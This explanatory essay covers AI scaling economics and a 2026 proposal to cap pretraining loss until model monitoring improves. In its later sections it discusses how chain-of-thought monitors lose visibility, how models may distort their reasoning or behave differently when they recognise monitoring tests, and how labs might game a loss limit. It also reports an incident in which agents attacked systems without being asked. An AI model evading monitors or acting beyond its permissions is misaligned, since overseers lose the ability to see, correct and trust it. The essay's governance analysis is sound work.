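In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar accounts within days, and Bloomberg's also covered Google and Anthropic. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". A month later, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever said that the field had reached "peak data". He expected pretraining as people knew it to end, because computing power was still growing but the supply of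 data from the internet was not.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Outsiders believed it had taken about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Its loss on OpenAI's code was 0.876, about 3% lower than GPT-4o's. With the 2020 exponent and no irreducible loss, a 3% reduction takes about twice the compute. That figure can't be compared directly with the tenfold estimate, which is relative to GPT-4, because GPT-4o came out a year after GPT-4 and probably had a better training recipe. OpenAI also has not published the compute for any of the three models. Bengio and colleagues judged GPT-4.5 consistent with the scaling laws, and no public evidence contradicts them.

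GPT-4.5 failed as a product because OpenAI's other models were better value. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's capability index, five points less than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5 and cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July.

### A cheap model from DeepSeek

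DeepSeek gave investors a different reason to doubt. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came within three points of o1 on the index. Epoch AI presumes R1 cost a fraction as much to develop. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the underlying model, cost $5.6 million, excluding research and failed experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

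R1 made investors fear that labs could get the same results with far fewer chips. It was not evidence that scaling had stopped working. Epoch AI regards R1 as part of a steady pattern in which new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing models to about a third each year. Whether lower costs reduce total spending depends on how much more customers buy. If AI work costs a third as much, total spending falls by a third when customers buy twice as much and rises by two thirds when they buy five times as much.

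The largest buyers bet on the second outcome. Within two weeks, too soon to have learned much from customers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had confirmed or announced capital spending of roughly $320 billion for 2025. A year later, their forecasts for 2026 came to about twice that. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

### What the labs scaled instead

OpenAI had shown an alternative to larger pretraining runs before the bad press began. In September 2024 it previewed o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Two charts published with the preview showed o1's score on a mathematics competition rising both with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the logarithm of the compute used to answer. This gave labs two new trends to extrapolate. By January 2025 Nvidia's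 chief executive, Jensen Huang, was presenting pretraining, post-training and test-time compute as three separate scaling laws.

Labs could scale up reinforcement learning easily at first because they had used so little compute on it. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. A further tenfold increase raises it to 200, and another to 1,100. A lab can manage the early increases with the chips it has, but the last one needs new data centres. According to Epoch AI, labs including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure.

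Test-time compute has to be paid for with every answer, so if models complete longer tasks only by using ever more compute on each, customers will eventually refuse to pay. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this probably doesn't explain most recent progress. One of its readers suggests comparing how fast the cost of an attempt doubles with how fast the length of the task doubles. If they double at the same rate, the model still costs the same per hour of human work.

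DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the clearest evidence of what reinforcement learning added, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released less than four weeks later, scored 139.7. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, so this one change in later training added more than a year of progress at that rate.

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index were 130, 133 and 140, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's public index gives similar figures:

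| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

Readers can compare losses only within a company. The two indices share some data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude 3.6 Sonnet starts at 129.9, so it may have been no better than 3.5, but the interval for 3.7 starts at 139.7.

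GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored about ten points lower on Epoch AI's index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the same index, 21 points higher than GPT-4.5.

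### A rescued plan, or returns that had moved

A sceptic could see this as an attempt to rescue the case for scaling. The industry had told investors that larger models would keep getting better. When the gains disappointed, companies replaced "more pretraining" with "more compute of any kind" and kept ordering chips. Huang's three laws also served Nvidia's interests, because it sells chips for all three purposes.

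The timing of the gains counts against this story. The 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's index dates from April 2024, and METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The press reports of a slowdown came after both dates, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely moving. The exact months are unreliable, because they depend on where two straight lines best fit the scores, and April is five months before OpenAI previewed o1. Still, models were improving unusually fast when newspapers reported that progress had slowed.

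Epoch AI tested four measures of ability and found strong evidence of faster progress on three, all of which lean on programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison. It also could not tell which change caused the acceleration on the other three measures, because labs adopted heavier reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning within a few months of each other.

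The gain may also have been a one-time increase. If reinforcement learning caused the doubling in pace that nostalgebraist sees once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic, labs that already use it should not expect a second doubling from it.

Returns had clearly shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it is less clear that budgets followed them. Labs could see o1's results before they committed more compute to reinforcement learning. Cloud companies had to decide much earlier, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Those that ordered capacity in 2023 for ever-larger pretraining runs were partly wrong about why it would be needed, but without it the labs could not have expanded reinforcement learning so quickly.

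For the same reason, the episode can't show which of the returns, overbelief and feedback hypotheses is right. They make different predictions about what happens to new orders when returns fall and stay down, but overall returns recovered too soon to test those predictions.

### When the loss fell again

Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, so the doubters of 2024 were wrong about pretraining too, or at least early. Text may still run out, but its limited supply had not stopped the loss from falling. Raschka had maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but not exhausted. He describes it as the stage that gives a model knowledge, which later training lets the model use. If he is right, reinforcement learning would have run short of knowledge to work with had pretraining ended.

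The recovery may also contain the episode's best example of a self-fulfilling belief. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and also had a "compute overhang", meaning computing capacity it had not yet managed to use for larger runs. OpenAI could have had one only because it and its suppliers kept expanding while the loss was flat. A lab that stopped ordering chips in 2024 because of the same flat curve would have been unable to train much larger models in 2026. On this account, spending that the curve did not justify at the time made possible the runs that later lowered the loss.

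Better data and methods may explain most of the fall in loss. The capability indices showed no matching acceleration, so customers may have gained less than the loss curve suggests.

### If everything weakened at once

Labs got past the slowdown because they had something else to scale. They might not have an alternative next time, if pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute all begin to yield smaller gains.

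In the earlier game between a lab and a chip maker, expanding cost each company 2 and paid each 5 if both expanded, so each needed to be at least 40% confident in the other. If the joint gain falls to 2.5, expanding brings an average payoff of

2.5p − 2

and the required confidence is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. A lab that needs three independent partners has to be more confident still in each of them:

| Joint gain | Confidence needed with one partner | Confidence needed in each of three partners |
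|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 74% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 67% | 87% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 93% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

Joint expansion is still profitable at a gain of 2.5, since each company would end up 0.5 ahead. But a chip maker that is 70% confident in the lab expands when the joint gain is 3 and waits when it is 2.8, so a 7% fall in the gain cuts its order from full size to zero. The lab can work this out, which gives it reason to be less confident that the chip maker will expand. That gives the chip maker reason to be even less confident in the lab, and so confidence can fall much further than the returns did.

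If each company were certain that the other would expand, both would keep expanding until the joint gain fell below 2. A forecast that everyone trusts can therefore keep companies building through a temporary dip, but it can also keep them building until there is almost no profit left. Real companies have different costs, so they would not all stop at the same point, and they can cut an order by a tenth instead of cancelling it. Total orders would therefore fall less abruptly than in a game with two players and two choices.

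### What would cushion the fall

Long contracts would help most. Suppose again that the lab promises to pay the chip maker 1 if the chip maker expands and the lab does not. With a joint gain of 2.5, the confidence each needs that the other will expand drops from 80% to 67% for the chip maker and to 57% for the lab, which would now owe money if it waited while the chip maker expanded. To bring the chip maker back to 40%, the lab would have to promise about 1.67, or five sixths of the chip maker's cost. A lab in a weakening market would find that promise expensive, and its suppliers would wonder whether it could pay.

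If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, the company would take in about $288 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Adding the $131 billion it has on hand makes $419 billion, but about $452 billion of its commitments fall due in that time. That would leave it about $33 billion short before paying salaries. It could probably close that gap by giving notice on its SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion. So flat revenue would not ruin Anthropic at once, but it would force the company to shrink its plans or find new investors.

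If new models stopped improving, customers would still pay for existing ones, but competitors would catch up and push prices down, so revenue might fall rather than stay flat. GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5's score within seven weeks at less than a thirtieth of the input price. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index in less than three months. A frontier lab can charge high prices largely because it releases its next model before rivals match its last one.

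Rivalry also keeps labs spending, up to a point. In the earlier game between two labs, scaling cost 4 and brought each lab 5 if both scaled. If all the gains from scaling fall by a fifth, that 5 becomes 4, and a lab that expects its rival to scale no longer profits from scaling too. The race could last longer if customers choose the best model even when it is only slightly better, because a lead would then keep most of its value as improvements shrank. Labs would be competing for customers without creating much that was new. That competition could sustain spending for a while, but it would do little to reassure lenders.

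### Who would find out first

The lab would know that returns had weakened long before anyone else. Outside estimates suggest the largest training runs last three to four months, as gw notes, and staff compare the loss with the forecast during a run. Customers can't use the model until the lab releases it, and evaluators then need time to test it.

A lab that sees bad results has good reasons to keep them private, especially if it is raising money or trying to keep researchers from leaving. Going public limits this secrecy somewhat, because American securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about facts that matter to its value. But the law does not require a lab to announce each disappointing run as it happens.

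Outsiders look at what labs and cloud companies order to judge whether they still believe in scaling. In February 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases, and investors worried that demand was weakening. Microsoft kept its annual budget of $80 billion. A company may cancel a lease because it has lost faith in scaling or because it has found a better site.

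Weaker returns at a single lab would probably have little effect on the industry. OpenAI's pretraining stalled for about three years while Anthropic's training loss kept falling, and chips that one lab doesn't want can go to another. A decline across all labs would be more dangerous, partly because each lab might mistake it for its own problem.

Suppose a lab's largest run disappoints. Before the run, its leaders gave a 10% chance that returns had weakened for everyone, in which case a bad result was certain. Otherwise they thought the lab had a 20% chance of a bad result through its own mistakes. The probability of a general decline is now

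0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

The leaders will probably blame the recipe and try again. Now suppose that two rivals have had equally bad runs and that mistakes at the three labs are independent. If the labs compared notes, they would put the probability of a general decline at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 93%

Each lab could spend billions trying to catch up with competitors who were no better off. When the three results became public, perhaps through a leak, everyone's estimate would jump from 36% to 93% at the same time. Secrecy would have postponed the fall in spending and made it steeper.

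### Slow deflation or sudden collapse

In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie contrasts a slow deflation of the AI boom with a sudden collapse. Contracts and construction times make the slow deflation more likely. If companies stopped ordering gigawatt data centres tomorrow, those already under construction would keep opening for about two years, and labs would go on training larger models in them.

Credit could fail much faster. In the earlier example, a lender who could recover $60 of every $100 by selling the chip racks needed repayment to be about 82% likely. But that recovery depends on demand for the racks. If several labs cut back together and the racks fetched only $20, the lender would need repayment to be 90% likely, just as repayment was becoming less likely. Guarantees would weaken at the same time, because a guarantor such as Broadcom also earns much of its income from AI chips. A lab that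 depends on new loans could run out of money while its models were still improving.

Growth in compute may slow even if investors stay confident. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips has been growing only 2.5-fold. Training compute can keep growing faster than chip supply only by taking a larger share of the chips. If a training run used 1% of one year's new chips, its successors would need 2% the next year, 4% the year after, and the entire supply in under seven years. If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth, a hundredfold increase would take five years instead of just under three.

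In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete. They argue that researchers also need compute to find better methods, so slower growth in compute would slow improvements in methods too. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Slowing compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to about twelve. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they find that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about seven years later than the simple trend implies.

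Their model rules out AI taking over enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. If AI does make research faster, labs could keep improving their models for some time after their suppliers stop expanding.

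## Using pretraining loss to agree on limits

AI companies could also slow down on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they agree on how low pretraining loss may go before they have better ways to monitor their models. Under this plan, companies would use loss curves to decide when to wait, as well as to justify building faster, as they have done so far.

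### What OpenAI proposed

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would choose a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

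OpenAI is close to that range. Its unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the 2026 pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 by the end of March. At its pace before 2026, OpenAI would need almost a year and a half to reach even 0.70.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before acting. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. This is a good reason to tie the limit to pretraining loss in particular.

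Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman calling the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

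Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, had made a broader case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spend it on safety.

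On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and OpenAI has suggested discussing perplexity as part of this. But the accord sets no limit on capability and creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

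### From a shared forecast to a shared limit

A numerical limit would give AI its first written technical target shared by rivals. It would set out what labs had to have ready before they could go further, rather than by a certain year, as the semiconductor roadmap did for chip makers. Much like one of the roadmap's red cells, it would show researchers everywhere that the industry needs a better monitor and doesn't know how to make one.

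Scaling laws would also make the limit easier to apply, because labs can forecast a large model's loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Before paying for a planned run, a lab could therefore work out whether it would cross the limit. It couldn't do this if the limit were based on an ability that first appears in the full-size model.

Shared knowledge isn't enough to make rivals hold back, though. A chip maker that learns its customer will expand has a reason to expand too. But in the earlier game between two labs, a lab that learned its rival would hold back could get 5 by scaling and only 3 by holding back too. A public promise to stop scaling would make the other lab more tempted to continue.

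A penalty can change this. Suppose a lab that crosses the limit while its rival holds loses 4 if anyone catches it, perhaps through a fine or a delayed release. If both labs cross, the agreement has collapsed and neither pays. Let d be the probability of being caught and p the probability that the rival holds. Holding then pays 3p on average, and crossing pays

p(5 − 4d) + (1 − p)

Holding is at least as good when p is 1 / (4d − 1) or more:

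| Chance of catching a breach | Confidence a lab needs that its rival will hold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 50% | 100% |

With good enough detection, the race has two stable outcomes, like the game between the lab and the chip maker. Each lab does what it expects the other to do, so a shared expectation that both will stay within the limit, or that both will cross it, fulfils itself. If the chance of detection is below 50%, a lab does better by crossing the limit even when it is sure the other won't.

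Agreement is harder with more labs. If a lab needs to be 50% confident that four independent rivals will all keep to the limit, it needs to be 84% confident in each one.

### Measuring every lab in the same way

Catching a breach requires comparing labs, and the published losses don't allow this. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. If the limit were 0.70 on each company's own test, Anthropic would have crossed it more than three years ago.

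One reason is that the companies use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their average losses are 0.76 and 0.58, and the second company appears to have passed 0.68 by a wide margin.

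This problem is fairly easy to solve. If the file has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.19 per character.

The test text is harder to agree on, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code. If a shared test were published, it could end up in the training data, and a model that had memorised it would score too well. An outside evaluator would therefore have to keep recent text secret and run it through each lab's models, including unreleased ones, which can be months ahead of the released models.

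Labs could instead limit how quickly each one's loss falls on its own test. oaoage reports that Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, and Mowshowitz would be content at first with comparisons between models from the same lab. A limit on the slope needs no common test, but it would let the leader keep its lead, which labs that are behind may not accept.

A lab could also raise its loss on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. More plausibly, a lab could leave some material out of pretraining and teach it at a later stage that the limit doesn't cover. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also raises concerns about such tricks, but considers a loss limit harder to game than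 a promise to write a convincing safety case, since the limit at least involves a concrete number.

An evaluator could look for models that are much more capable than their loss suggests. But an honest lab with a better method of reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern, so the evaluator would also have to see how the lab trained the model. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees, so that they can examine training as well as finished models, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. This access is a much better basis for a limit than a graph that each company produces itself. Anthropic committed to giving such access on its own in September and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

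### Where to put the line

Even a perfectly measured loss does not show which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from one company's models, and the dangerous abilities might arrive earlier or much later.

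The choice is harder because the lowest possible loss is unknown. On OpenAI's test, a fall from 0.732 to 0.70 removes 24% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only 7% if it is 0.30. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki named this problem too, along with the difficulty of comparing labs, the lack of a link to practical safety tests, and progress outside pretraining.

They still think the idea is worthwhile. They analysed a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and concluded that it would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing. They think loss limits could be one part of the best scheme. Such a scheme would be closer than the simple version to the original proposal, since Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements".

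### Progress that pretraining loss misses

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and 2025 had nearly the same loss but steadily higher capability scores. According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that labs can alter the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

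Pachocki's September essay supports that last concern. If a lab trains a model with apparently good values hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, the model can learn to distort its reasoning to reach them. But the essay also gives a reason to prefer this risk. A monitor can read the reasoning when progress comes from writing it out, whereas progress in pretraining lets a model work without written reasoning. Which kind of progress is safer depends on whether the reasoning stays readable and honest under heavy reinforcement learning. Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this reasoning is already diminishing.

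Kaplan would instead measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to the actual dangers than pretraining loss is, especially the measure of research speedup, because Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. They are also easier to dispute. Capability benchmarks become uninformative once models score near the maximum, and a model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitoring may behave differently during it. Pretraining loss on ordinary text is probably less vulnerable to these problems, so it makes sense to keep measuring it too.

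Supporters of a loss limit compare it with the compute limits that some laws use now. Tenobrus, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, is unsure that perplexity is quite the right metric but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A lab that finds a better training recipe can lower its loss while staying under a compute limit. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes.

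Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit, using the same 19 open-weight models and the formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. Models of equal loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

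If the same ratio held at the closed labs, a limit could at most halve the pace. Progress that would have taken one year would take about 23 months, a delay of 11 months. Across Ivanov's interval, the delay ranges from 4 to 22 months. Ivanov points out that half speed is better than full speed and might be the right amount of slowing. The central estimate of 11 months is also close to the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

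The true delay would probably be smaller, however. Ivanov observed labs that were free to improve pretraining. If a limit prevented that, they would put more people and chips into reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and models would probably improve faster at a fixed loss than they did in Ivanov's data. The study also covers only models that already used reasoning, so it leaves out the jump when labs introduced it. OpenAI gained 22 points on Anthropic's index in about 11 months, between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss, so a loss limit would not have slowed that gain.

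### The chips would keep arriving

A limit on pretraining loss would not stop labs from buying chips. Their contracts run for years, and they can use the computing capacity to serve customers, run experiments and do reinforcement learning. If lenders and suppliers expected the limit to be temporary, they would have little reason to stop financing and building more capacity.

Labs could then make a large jump when they lifted the limit. Suppose a lab stops at a loss of 0.70 for a year while its compute grows 2.5-fold, about the rate at which the computing power of new chips grows. With the 2020 exponent and no floor, a single larger run would lower the loss to about 0.67, past the whole range that worries Pachocki. Improvements in data and methods during the wait would lower it further. The next limit would therefore have to be ready before labs lifted the first, with enough room between the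 two for evaluators to study what had changed.

### Why one company may not hold back alone

Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling alone if necessary, but that the problem required broader measures. In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI is steering its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier, but that this doesn't make it right for the field as a whole to greatly accelerate such research. This is very close to the position of a lab in the earlier game, which scales even though it would prefer that every lab held off.

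Pachocki also sees a serious argument for speed, because defenders will need powerful models to protect computer systems against other AI. A company that stops alone gives up some of that defence without preventing others from building AI that could attack those systems.

Anthropic is in a similar position. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as committing the company to slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Basu reports that a leaked version set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic must also pay for about $900 billion of commitments, mostly out of future revenue. If it stopped improving its models while competitors continued, it could lose the customers whose money it needs. This would be less likely if every lab slowed down together, because customers would have no better models to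 switch to.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

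Legislation would help with the penalty, and it might also be needed to allow the agreement in the first place. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may conflict with competition law, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons. The companies in the White House accord accept that governments may eventually turn its measures into law, but they have no legal duty to follow them until then.

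Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei is proposing a slowdown while Anthropic is winning the race. The idea evidently appeals to Anthropic's rivals too, since Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But Karpf's objection is still a strong argument for having someone other than the leading labs set the limit and check compliance.

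### Developers outside the discussion

The accord covers six American companies. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, and neither did Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anyone can download the weights of the Chinese labs' models, so a limit on the signers would keep comparable models off the market only briefly.

A lab outside the agreement could close a small gap quickly. If it is 5 points behind on Epoch AI's index and keeps improving by 13.3 points a year while the labs inside slow to 6.9, it would catch up in about nine months. Catching up might take longer if some of its progress comes from learning from the leaders' models, or if it can't get enough chips.

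Amodei's plan for this is to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump has turned down calls for the US to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi. Without such cooperation, American labs could keep to a common limit only as long as they were willing to let their lead shrink.
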